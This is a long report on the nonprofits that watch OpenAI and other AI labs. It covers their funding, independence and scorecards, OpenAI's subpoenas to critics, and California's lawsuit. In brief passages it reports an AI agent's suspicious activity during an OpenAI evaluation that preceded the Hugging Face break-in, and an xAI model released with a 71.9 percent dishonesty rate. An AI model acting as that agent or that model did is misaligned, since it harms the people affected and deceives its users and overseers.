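### Watching whether OpenAI keeps the agreement

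EyesOnOpenAI used the trial evidence before the jury reached a verdict. On May 6, 2026, it asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the charity's assets and to examine whether the Foundation's board could supervise the company. It also wrote to the SEC, asking it to pause OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public, or attach conditions, until the company fully disclosed the risks of its unusual structure. The coalition was appealing to the interests of investors, who could lose money if a court later ordered the company to give the charity more shares.

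The Not For Private Gain coalition has monitored the agreement. In November 2025 it listed five signs that would show whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. One was that the Safety and Security Committee, made up of part-time directors, would get its own staff. By September 2026 the coalition had found no public evidence of such staff, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants.

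The Hugging Face break-in made this more important. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI staff linked suspicious agent activity to one of the company's evaluations on June 27, but advised that stopping it "was not required." The attack followed two weeks later. The agreement covers safety decisions like whether to stop a dangerous test, but the public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. The coalition wants OpenAI to answer this in its first annual report on the mission, which was due around the end of October.

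#### The OpenAI Report Card

A year after the agreement, the *OpenAI Report Card* graded how well the company had followed it. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition almost certainly published the card, because the card quotes a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own, and that letter matches the coalition's.

The card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent." The main evidence is that just two of the Foundation's eleven directors, Kolter and Paul Christiano, serve only on its board. OpenAI appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, seven weeks before the deadline for a second such director.

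This verdict is fair. The agreement required two, and nine of the eleven directors still have divided loyalties. The card omits a small legal puzzle. California's memorandum calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could mean someone already on it in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Delaware's version simply requires two directors who aren't on the company's board, and OpenAI clearly satisfies that.

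The card also lists business deals revealed in the Musk trial. Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a supplier in which Altman, Brockman and another director own shares. The card calls this "self-dealing," but the facts it gives show only conflicts of interest. Whether anyone abused those conflicts depends on who approved the contracts and whether the terms were fair.

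The card's verdict on safety, that OpenAI "removed safety from its mission and has dismantled safety teams since," is harsher and less accurate. The memorandum left the mission in the charity's certificate of incorporation unchanged, so the removal refers to OpenAI's wording of its mission statement elsewhere. The card also lists four safety teams that OpenAI closed over roughly two years, but two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024, before the agreement. The other two closures are still relevant, particularly that of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

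OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the card. Its closest thing to an answer came in November, when California sued it.

#### California goes to court

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its allegedly risky practices and give up any profits from them.

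OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

Bonta has shown that he is willing to take OpenAI to court despite its value to California's economy, but this is not the case the coalitions requested. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance on its first page, not its charity law. The attack would probably have prompted an investigation even if nobody had been monitoring the memorandum. Still, the suit could help the coalitions if it forces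 OpenAI to reveal what the Foundation's directors knew.

### Whether the critics served a rival

OpenAI told Bonta in May 2025 that the petitioners' legal positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall." OpenAI mainly meant Musk, who had raised more than $12 billion for his AI company, xAI.

Musk did benefit from some of this work. Encode and the former employees filed briefs on his side, and the April petition used his $97.4 billion bid to argue that the charity's assets were worth more. If the judge had granted the injunction that Encode supported, OpenAI might have lost part of SoftBank's money while xAI kept raising money.

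Encode has denied that Musk funds it. The groups also wanted the charity to keep control and receive a fair price, whereas Musk sought as much as $134 billion in court. Not For Private Gain accepted the October agreement as an improvement and began monitoring it, but Musk took his case to trial. OpenAI adopted the critics' central demand in May 2025, when it announced that the charity would stay in control, so it would be hard for it to dismiss that demand as a competitor's tactic.

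Almost any successful challenge to one company helps its competitors, so that benefit reveals little about the challenger's motives. A better test is whether the group also criticizes competitors when they do something similar. The Midas Project passes because it publicized xAI's broken promise about dishonest models. EyesOnOpenAI can't pass because it watches only one company, but it has a decent reason for doing so, since no other leading AI developer is under a charity's control.

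## Where the money comes from

In 2025, as part of its defense against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it. It demanded, among other things, all information about their funders and donations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena to Encode a routine step to clarify the group's involvement and funding.

Ekō, an international consumer watchdog that campaigns against large companies, got one too. It had already told OpenAI that over 70 percent of its money came from small online donations by individuals, and that it had run several campaigns against Musk in the past year. Tyler Johnston said the Midas Project had never taken money from Musk and would have told OpenAI so if asked.

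Outsiders can follow the money in detail for only one of the eight groups below, the Future of Life Institute (FLI).

| Group | Latest known annual spending | Largest known funders | Money from AI companies | Names its donors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | $46.2 million (2025), including $26.7 million in grants to others | Lightcone Foundation, which holds part of Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift | Refuses it | The main ones |
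| The Midas Project | About $50,000 (rate in late 2024) | Individuals; Survival and Flourishing Fund ($31,000) | Refuses it, from executives too | One fund, but not individuals |
| Encode | Unclear | FLI or Lightcone (2024, amount unclear) | Unclear | Unclear |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| LASST | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| The Signals Network | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
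| SaferAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; it helped G42 write its safety framework | Unclear |
| Ekō | Unclear | Small online donors (over 70 percent) | Unclear | Only as a group |

"Unclear" doesn't mean that a group is hiding anything. Most American charities file a yearly tax return that anyone can read, so readers could fill some of these gaps. But the smallest charities disclose the least. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a charity that takes in less than $50,000 a year only has to send the tax authority an electronic postcard. One with less than $200,000 in revenue and $500,000 in assets can file a short form. The AI Whistleblower Initiative started in Berlin and SaferAI in France, so American rules may not apply to them.

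Even a full return shows how much a charity received but usually not who gave it, because the public copy leaves out donors' names. It does list the grants the charity made, so the easiest way to find a watchdog's institutional funders is often to search the funders' returns.

Johnston faced this question soon after he launched the Midas Project. A reader complained that its website named neither staff nor supporters, so a competitor of the targeted company could be behind it. Johnston answered that the group's legally required filings would cover its funding, and that contributors needed privacy because the work could make powerful enemies. The subpoenas later showed that he was right about the enemies, but the filings wouldn't have resolved the reader's doubt, since they don't normally name donors.

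### How FLI came to have an endowment

FLI spent about $469,000 in 2020, according to ProPublica's copies of its tax returns. In 2021 it recorded $670.5 million in contributions, almost all of which presumably came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

The gift was partly an accident. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* gives Buterin's account. The creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, had sent him half of all their tokens to promote the coin. The tokens were soon worth more than $1 billion on paper. Buterin expected the price to collapse, so he quickly sold some and donated the proceeds to various causes. He then gave half of the remaining tokens to a medical relief effort in India and half to FLI.

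He thought FLI would get much less than the paper value, because few people were trading the token and a large sale would push the price down. By his account, FLI raised around $500 million. That is roughly consistent with its tax return, which shows a loss of $123.6 million on the assets it sold that year, leaving about $547 million of the recorded contributions.

FLI passed most of the money on to other charities, granting them $372.7 million in 2022, according to its 2023 financial statement. The largest known grant was $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation. Kindora, a site that compiles data about funders, dates this grant to 2025 in its profile *Future of Life Institute*. That is almost certainly wrong, because Lightcone's 2022 tax return, as summarized by the data site Siviq, already shows $163.3 million in revenue.

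Lightcone now provides nearly all of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) funding. FLI's *Financial Statements* list $45.2 million from Lightcone in 2025, and according to the auditor's notes, one donor supplied 99 percent of that year's revenue. FLI says it has received more than 1,800 donations since it started, but in 2025 all donors other than Lightcone gave a total of about $37,000.

FLI gets 99 percent of its revenue from one donor, Lightcone, but this is less precarious than it would normally be because the two charities share leaders. Max Tegmark chairs FLI and leads Lightcone, and FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. Lightcone in effect holds FLI's savings, which explains how FLI could spend $46.2 million in a year and finish it with only $4.3 million in net assets, enough for about five weeks at that rate.

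#### What FLI spends it on

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave $26.7 million, more than half of its 2025 spending, to other organizations as grants. It spent the remaining $19.5 million on its own work. FLI's *Finances* breaks this down into $6.5 million for contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million for media and outreach, $5.0 million for staff, $1.7 million for events and travel, and about $0.5 million for office and other costs.

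These categories don't show how much of the money went to the AI Safety Index. The index needs a few researchers, seven reviewers and a survey, so it probably accounts for a small part of the total. FLI is mostly a grantmaker and advocacy group, so its budget is a poor basis for estimating what a scorecard costs.

It also gives grants to other watchdogs. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists Encode among the organizations that received grants from Lightcone in 2024. But FLI may have paid Encode directly, because the profile also describes programs that FLI runs, and Encode isn't in the list of recent grants that Kindora takes from Lightcone's tax returns. Either way, the money appears to have come from the same group of charities, and Encode's founder later graded AI companies for FLI.

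FLI takes no government money and refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence. It names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. FLI was less strict in its early years, when Musk paid for its first AI safety grant program. He had not yet founded an AI company when FLI started in 2014, but he helped found OpenAI the next year. It is unclear from the wording of the ban on company donations whether FLI would now accept a personal gift from someone who runs such a company.

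### Buterin's disagreement with FLI

In 2026 Buterin said publicly that his gift did not mean he agreed with FLI's current approach. He had liked its 2021 plans, which covered risks from biology, nuclear weapons and AI, along with work to promote peace and better public reasoning. Since then, he said, FLI had turned to cultural and political campaigning. FLI had told him it changed direction because artificial general intelligence was getting close and somebody had to counter the AI companies' lobbying budgets.

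Buterin worries that well-funded political campaigns can produce results that are "both authoritarian and fragile," even if nobody intended that. A government alarmed about AI might, for example, ban open-source models or back one approved company. He also thinks making models refuse dangerous requests is a weak solution, because people can get around the refusals. Such approaches, he said, "make the rest of the world your enemy." He would rather pay for technology that helps people defend themselves, and has recently put about $40 million into secure hardware and related systems.

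Buterin's criticism is mainly about FLI's campaigns, such as its call for a ban on superintelligence, but part of it resembles Mistral's complaint that the AI Safety Index penalizes open-weight models. He does not object, in his reported remarks, to checking whether companies keep their promises.

He can't do much about his disagreement except talk about it and fund other things. He attached no conditions to the gift, and the Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says he has no role in the institute's decisions.

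This gives FLI real independence. Buterin, its largest donor, publicly disagreed with it, and it kept all the money it already had. If he had instead promised $50 million a year for ten years, renewable each January, FLI would have had to consider each year whether a new campaign was worth the risk of losing his funding.

That arrangement would also have given someone outside FLI the power to object if it used the money badly. The main check on FLI is its own five-member board. An unconditional gift shields the board's bad decisions from outside interference as well as its good ones, so the board's judgment matters more. Few watchdogs will face this problem, because gifts rarely turn out to be worth half a billion dollars when the donor expected much less.

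### Why institutions hesitate to fund the Midas Project

The Midas Project had far less money in its early days. Late in 2024, Johnston had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, which he expected to last about a year. FLI's 2025 budget for media and outreach alone was more than 100 times that amount.

The largest institutional grant to Johnston's group, the Midas Project, was $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Johnston had asked for about $150,000, and the fund had not explained why it gave less. He was the only full-time employee. Another $30,000 would have let him hire a second, which he considered the best use of additional money. He also told donors that he might rather close the group than run it at that size indefinitely, because he believed companies would take such campaigns seriously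 only once they reached a critical mass.

The institutional funders who found his work too adversarial were especially worried about reputational and legal risk. Their caution is understandable. A foundation might give $10 million a year to technical researchers who need access to OpenAI's models. If it also gave $100,000 to a group that accuses OpenAI of breaking the law, OpenAI might become less helpful to those researchers, so the small grant could endanger the large ones even if it was the better use of $100,000.

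The San Francisco Foundation, which helped lead the April 2025 petition to California's attorney general, received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. This showed other foundations that they might face legal demands too if they joined a challenge to OpenAI. The Midas Project was also subpoenaed. Johnston said that insurers then refused to cover the group because of the news coverage, and suggested that making critics uninsurable might be an effective way to silence them.

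OpenAI may not have meant to do this. Ray Seilie, a litigator, pointed out that the company could have made Encode's general counsel answer questions under oath for a day but only asked him for documents, which suggested that it was sincerely looking for links to Musk. But insurers and foundations respond to the expected cost of a dispute, so even a sincere subpoena can make a small critic harder to fund.

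Johnston also acknowledged that his group had no strong record in 2024 of changing what AI companies did, and that its campaigns might turn companies' employees against safety concerns. Some funders may therefore have turned him down because they doubted the work would succeed, and mentioned risk because that was more polite. He said no potential funder had ever given him specific constructive feedback.

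The Midas Project has evidently grown since then. It now has other writers, runs Watchtower and has twice accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Its current budget is unclear, so the 2024 figures are a better guide to the cost of starting a watchdog than of running one. Its fundraising page, *The Midas Project*, includes a joint appeal for the group and LASST that had raised $490 from five people. Both groups obviously pay their staff from other sources, but the small total suggests that a small watchdog would find it hard to copy Ekō.

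Ekō can rely on small donors partly because it runs campaigns on many subjects and asks a large audience for money. With an average gift of $20, a group would need 5,000 gifts a year to raise $100,000. Someone who has just read about a scandal might give $20, but it is harder to interest thousands of people in comparing system cards.

### Donors who got rich from AI

Some philanthropists who fund AI safety have also invested in AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021 (Financial Express, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, 2026). Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in the same round. By May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and on October 26 it filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market. It is unclear how much of the company either man still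 owns, but at that valuation even a 0.1% stake would be worth $965 million.

Tallinn has closer ties to the watchdogs. He has donated to FLI and has sat on its board since its founding. FLI says he is one of five directors, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy, and that no other donor influences its positions. FLI refuses Anthropic's money and ranks Anthropic first in its index, but Tallinn, who helps govern FLI, was an early investor in Anthropic. The Midas Project's $31,000 also came from a fund that Tallinn largely finances. He was already rich from Skype, and nobody can say which company his donations came from, but he will probably have more to give if Anthropic does well.

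It is unclear whether any of Moskovitz's money reaches the eight groups in the table. Both he and Tallinn would lose money if a watchdog's findings badly damaged Anthropic, whatever their reasons for investing in it. They might reasonably say they invested because they hoped the company would be safer than its rivals.

#### The founders' pledge

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged 80 percent of their personal equity to philanthropy, according to Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut*. Mint reports estimates that their combined shares could be worth as much as $200 billion, though the individual holdings it lists would total about $166 billion if the company is worth $1.5 trillion. The pledges would then be worth roughly $130 billion to $160 billion. The shares do not yet have a market price, and a pledge can take decades to carry out.

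If watchdogs received a thousandth of the lower figure, they would get $130 million, almost three times what FLI spent in 2025. But the Midas Project refuses contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. FLI's rule is less explicit about individuals, though it would be odd for FLI to refuse Anthropic's money and accept Dario Amodei's. Watchdogs therefore often have the strongest reason to refuse money from the people with the most to give to AI safety.

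Anthropic's founders could still indirectly help watchdogs that can't accept their money. If the founders paid for technical safety research, donors who now support that research would have more left to give to those watchdogs. Coefficient Giving or Tallinn could redirect money this way without any founder knowing which watchdog benefited. This would work less well if the other donors also owned Anthropic shares.

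#### Employees and the OpenAI Foundation

Gifts from ordinary employees are harder to judge. The Midas Project's written rule would allow a $5,000 gift from an Anthropic engineer, because the money would come from neither the company nor one of its leaders. Such gifts seem fairly harmless when they are small and come from many people at different companies. But if employees of one company provided a third of a watchdog's budget, they would have considerable influence over it, even if none of them held a leadership role. The Midas Project could refuse such gifts, because its policy also lets it decline any gift that might compromise its independence or appear to.

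Readers usually can't tell how much money a group receives from AI company employees. An employee who wants privacy can give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a large charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation. The charity is then the legal donor. Grants between institutions can be just as hard to trace. Kindora lists three grants, totaling $20.75 million, from Lightcone to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a major host of such accounts. The stated purposes mention only the mission of Lightcone or a related foundation, so they don't show who eventually received the money, or whether anyone has.

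The OpenAI Foundation is a charity, but most of its wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and the two boards have almost the same members. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. A grant from the foundation to a watchdog would not technically be a corporate contribution, but the directors of the company under scrutiny would decide whether to renew it. A watchdog that wants to refuse such grants should say so in its policy, because "we take no company money" doesn't clearly cover a charity that owns a quarter of the company.

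### What happens if a donor leaves

How much a watchdog risks when a donor leaves depends on whether it already has the money. Buterin could not have hurt FLI's 2025 budget by leaving, because he had handed over the money four years earlier. The main risk to FLI is that Lightcone will run out of money. Kindora appears to put Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, probably in 2024. Without investment gains, that would cover less than four years of grants to FLI at the 2025 level. If FLI stopped making grants and funded only its own work, which costs $19.5 million a year, the same sum would last about nine years.

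Those cuts would affect FLI's grantees first. An organization that depends on FLI's grants could lose its funding while FLI still had plenty of money, and Encode may be one of the groups affected. A drawback of having one watchdog fund another is that a single board's decision can weaken both at once.

A group that depends on each new grant to keep running has less time to react if it loses one. Johnston's description suggests that the Midas Project's $50,000 in late 2024 included $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, the group would have had only $19,000 without that grant, enough for less than five months instead of a year. Its founder was its only full-time employee, so it had nobody else to lay off.

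The damage from a sudden loss of funding also depends on the kind of work. An amicus brief remains in the court's record after its authors run out of money. A scorecard goes out of date, as AI Lab Watch did, but somebody can restart it later from the same public documents. A tracker that stops copying companies' policies for six months may never recover the versions it missed. Whistleblowers have the most to lose. A retaliation case can last for years, so an insider who sued because a fund had promised to pay could lose her lawyer halfway through. The fund can prevent this by setting aside the expected cost of each case before it accepts the client, but it can then help fewer people.

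Having several donors helps only if they don't all stop giving for the same reason. Suppose a watchdog gets half its money from an investor in Anthropic and half from former employees of OpenAI. A crash in AI shares could make both poorer in the same week. Companies under financial pressure might cut their safety teams at about the same time, when the watchdog would have the most to check. A year's expenses in the bank would protect it better than a third donor whose wealth also depends on AI shares.

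## When funding should change how far a watchdog is trusted

Readers can check some of a watchdog's findings for themselves, whoever paid for the work. The Midas Project reported that xAI released a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent a week after setting a limit of 50 percent. If OpenAI had secretly paid for that report, people would rightly be angry, but the rate would still be above the limit. But nobody outside the panel can check exactly how reviewers arrived at a C+ for governance, so it matters more who chose the reviewers and who funded the work.

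### Four kinds of independence

A watchdog can be independent of the company it examines, that company's rivals, its own donors' opinions, and the need to keep raising money, but few are independent of all four.

A group counts as a watchdog only if the company it examines can't stop its work. It can more easily lose its independence from that company's rivals without noticing, because people who invest in one AI company often fund AI safety groups too. Its independence from a donor's opinions depends mostly on whether the donor can still stop paying.

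The need to raise money can also bias a watchdog whose donors don't interfere. Suppose a tracker checks 50 promises and finds that companies kept 49. An honest report would be dull, and dull reports don't raise much money, so the group has a reason to dwell on the one promise that wasn't kept. This makes it harsher on every company, whereas funding from a company's rival would make it harsher only on that company.

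Fundraising can also make a group too gentle. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a foundation, so it doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. Nonprofits therefore can't count on grants from it, but a group that hopes for one may still soften what it publishes about OpenAI.

| Independent of | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | The Midas Project |
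|---|---|---|
| The companies it examines | Yes; it refuses their money | Yes; it refuses their money and their executives' |
| Their rivals | Mostly, but a board member was an early investor in Anthropic | Mostly, but the same investor largely finances a fund that gave it $31,000 |
| A donor's opinions | Yes; its largest donor disagrees with it and can't take the money back | Unclear, because its individual donors are private |
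| The need to keep raising money | Yes, for a few years | No, at least in 2024 |

### Conflicts of interest, shared beliefs and errors

Suppose a donor owns shares in Anthropic and pays for a scorecard that grades the company. The donor has a conflict of interest even if every grade is accurate, because the conflict comes from owning the shares and would end if the donor sold them.

Now suppose the donor owns no shares and pays for the scorecard because she thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. She picked the people she funds because they think so too, and they would probably give the same grades if somebody else paid. But donors with one outlook can fill a field with groups that share it, and readers may then mistake agreement among those groups for independent confirmation. This can happen even when the graders are honest, so the remedy is to have someone with a different outlook grade the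 same evidence.

A watchdog can make an error without being influenced by a stake in the outcome or a belief. The *OpenAI Report Card* claims that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Anyone can see what is wrong with that claim by reading OpenAI's agreement with California, and knowing who funded the card wouldn't help. Funding becomes relevant if a group makes many errors and nearly all of them hurt the same company.

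### Which findings need the most trust

Readers need almost no trust in the Midas Project to assess its claim that OpenAI published no risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra, because if the claim were false, OpenAI could refute it by citing a page number. Whether California law required OpenAI to publish the tiers is harder to judge, but the law and OpenAI's framework are both public, and OpenAI has a strong incentive to point out a misreading. A reader who compares the accusation with the reply usually doesn't need to know who funded either.

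Readers have to take more on trust with grades, though how much depends on what the graders publish. SaferAI publicly explains every score, while FLI keeps its individual reviewers' grades confidential. If the same investor funded both, readers should worry more about FLI's grades than SaferAI's.

A watchdog's choice of targets is the hardest thing to check. Suppose two companies each break five of twenty promises, and an investor in one of them funds a tracker that examines only the other. A reader could quickly confirm all five failures and still wrongly conclude that the unexamined company is more reliable. To discover the mistake, she would have to check that company's twenty promises herself.

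Confidential evidence also requires a lot of trust. If a whistleblower group reports that an unnamed engineer saw a company skip a test, readers can judge the report only by the group's past accuracy and its reasons for wanting the story to be true, some of which may come from its funding.

### What experiments show about disclosed funding

Readers discount work when they learn that an interested party paid for it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whom the summary named as the funder: a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency), or nobody.

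Naming a drug company as a trial's funder multiplied the odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug by 0.68, compared with naming no funder. If half the doctors would otherwise have been willing, that would lower the share to about 40 percent. Rigor had a larger effect, with a highly rigorous trial multiplying the odds by 3.07 compared with a moderately rigorous one. That would raise the share from half to about 75 percent.

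The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they marked down company-funded trials at every level of rigor. Some discount seems reasonable even when the methods look sound, though it looks unfair to a company that paid for an excellent trial. A funder can influence choices that readers don't see, such as which treatment to use as the comparison. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of earlier research on drug and device studies, found that company-sponsored studies were 34 percent more likely to reach favorable conclusions, and the usual checks on a study's quality did not explain the difference.

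Disclosure can also affect the people who make it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) had students estimate the value of coins in jars after a brief look from a distance. Other students examined the jars more closely and advised them. Some of the advisers earned more when the estimate was too high:

| | Average advice | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
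| Estimators didn't know how the adviser was paid | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| Estimators knew | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Estimators who knew about the payment discounted the advice by $2.67 more. But the advisers knew the payment had been disclosed and had raised their advice by $4.00, so the estimates still went up. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned people.

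None of this research involved watchdogs, and a student advising a stranger about coins has less reputation to lose than a nonprofit. But it suggests that a disclosure such as "funded by an investor in Anthropic" won't work well by itself. Readers don't know how much to discount, and may discount the checkable findings as heavily as the grades. A watchdog would help readers more by telling them which of its findings could affect the investor and where to find the evidence for them.

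### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that by October 2025, at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had revealed that the company had subpoenaed them. They were Encode, the Midas Project, FLI, Ekō, the San Francisco Foundation, LASST and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI), which had backed a California bill that could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. Futurism attributes the same count to NBC News.

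OpenAI made nine requests of Encode, which Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later published and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reprinted. Six were about Musk, Meta, people or groups that OpenAI associated with them, or attempts to buy OpenAI. The other three went further:

- the name of everyone who had ever funded Encode, with the amount and date of each contribution
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure, and any change to either
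- all documents and communications about SB 53, the California safety law, or its potential impact on OpenAI

OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said the company wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. LASST reportedly had to search for documents about two other California bills.

The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, got similar demands about their funders and OpenAI's structure. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) quotes an X thread in which Johnston wrote that OpenAI had in practice asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organization and former employee the group had talked to about the restructuring. The group had helped produce *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report based partly on confidential conversations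 with former employees. If the group had complied fully, OpenAI would have learned who those former employees were.

#### OpenAI's reasons

Kwon said that Encode, whose funding was not "fully disclosed," was one of the first outside groups to file in support of Musk. He found this strange for a safety organization and wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in hurting OpenAI. He argued much the same about the Midas Project, which he described as newly formed. Johnston replied that the project was 19 months old and had publicly said that Musk's xAI made OpenAI look saintly.

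OpenAI was interested in more people than Musk. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, said it wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Al-Sibai's *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI* adds that the possible targets included Dustin Moskovitz and the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, who had both invested in Anthropic.

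OpenAI's question was fair, because Encode had chosen to file in a lawsuit between two rival companies, and the judge and the public had good reason to care whether either company was paying Encode. But Kwon was wrong to find Encode's position suspicious in itself. OpenAI planned to end a charity's control over a company that says it may build AGI, and a group worried about AI safety would oppose that whether or not Musk did.

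The demand for documents about SB 53 is the hardest to defend. OpenAI could have asked only for communications with Musk about the bill, but it requested all documents about it while the legislature was still debating it. Kwon answered that "all" is standard language and that lawyers negotiate to narrow such requests. That is true of many lawsuits, but Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's written objections, so the request to Encode was not narrowed. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that the episode "doesn't seem great."

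#### What came of them

Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI that it had no relationship with him months before OpenAI subpoenaed it. Encode refused to hand over anything, on the grounds that Musk didn't fund it. Kwon gave a slightly different account, saying that Calvin's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to answer other requests, and that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered when evidence gathering ended.

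No judge appears to have ruled on whether the nonprofits had to comply. In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy it said the court was reconsidering after "having seen the scope" of what OpenAI wanted. The remark suggests skepticism, but it was not a ruling on Encode or the Midas Project.

The subpoenas have not led to any public evidence that Musk funded the groups. OpenAI suspected CANI partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025) reports that OpenAI also filed a complaint with the state's political ethics agency, accusing CANI of breaking lobbying rules and hiding ties to Musk. The outcome of the complaint is unclear. OpenAI had a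 better reason to ask about CANI's donors than about the Midas Project's, because CANI was too new for its funding to appear in tax records. The Midas Project's tax return already showed that it had brought in less than $75,000 in a year, so any money from Musk that year would have been small.

OpenAI's subpoenas cost the groups money whether or not they answered them. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. At least one of the insurers that refused to cover the Midas Project cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that fighting such a subpoena can cost as much as answering it. He said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

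#### What a donation from Musk would have shown

If OpenAI had found a large donation from Musk to Encode, it would have proved that Encode was lying and given readers good reason to doubt everything else Encode had asked them to take on trust, such as its account of private negotiations over SB 53. The donation would also have suggested why Encode had chosen this case and this company. The size would matter, because a $60,000 gift to a group with a budget of $75,000 a year would make it dependent on the donor, while $500 from an xAI employee would mean very little.

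A donation from Musk would not have shown that the arguments in Encode's brief were wrong. Encode argued that the December 2024 plan would weaken OpenAI's commitment to safety, and anyone could compare that claim with the plan. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who do not depend on Musk for money, raised similar concerns. The donation also would not have affected the outcome of the trial, because the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in advance, and a secret campaign might have been relevant to its countersuit over Musk's takeover bid.

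The one documented link between Musk and Encode is remote. Musk paid for FLI's first AI safety grants, and FLI or Lightcone later gave money to Encode, but almost all of that money apparently came from Vitalik Buterin's gift. If Encode's funding counted as Musk's money, OpenAI's would too, since he gave OpenAI $38 million.

### A scorecard that ranks Anthropic first

O'Leary's question about investors in competitors applies better to the AI Safety Index, in which FLI ranks Anthropic first. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, sits on FLI's board.

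The published grades rule out one way FLI could have favored Anthropic, which is by giving more weight to the domains where the company does well. Anthropic had the highest grade in four of the six domains in 2026 and tied for the highest in the other two, Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. Another company could come first only if nearly all the weight went to those two, where letter grades may conceal small differences.

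Any favoritism would have to be in the choice of indicators, evidence or reviewers. Some public evidence suggests the opposite. Reviewers harshly criticized Anthropic for giving up its pause pledge and explicitly weighed military work only against Anthropic, although other companies do it too. FLI also counts it against Anthropic that it hasn't endorsed the statement on superintelligence. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch also rank Anthropic first, although the scorecards share some evidence. So Tallinn's investment is a good reason to look closely at the index, but not to reject its ranking.

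The investment would matter more for other kinds of work. Suppose a worse grade from FLI would lower Anthropic's $965 billion value by 0.01 percent, while a watchdog that persuaded a state to block an important release would lower it by 5 percent. Both effects are invented. Someone who owned 0.1 percent of the company, a stake worth $965 million, would lose $96,500 from the grade and about $48 million from the blocked release. An investor therefore has little reason to care about a C+ but a strong reason not to pay for a legal challenge to Anthropic.

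Readers should therefore look at which companies watchdogs accuse, as well as how they grade them. The Midas Project's two allegations under SB 53 were both against OpenAI. This could be a sign of bias, but it may also be harder to find violations at Anthropic. Gallagher complained, under the Midas Project's name, that Anthropic wrote its framework to be easy to pass. A skeptic could test this explanation by checking Anthropic's latest system cards against its framework in the same way.

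### Critics funded by the industry

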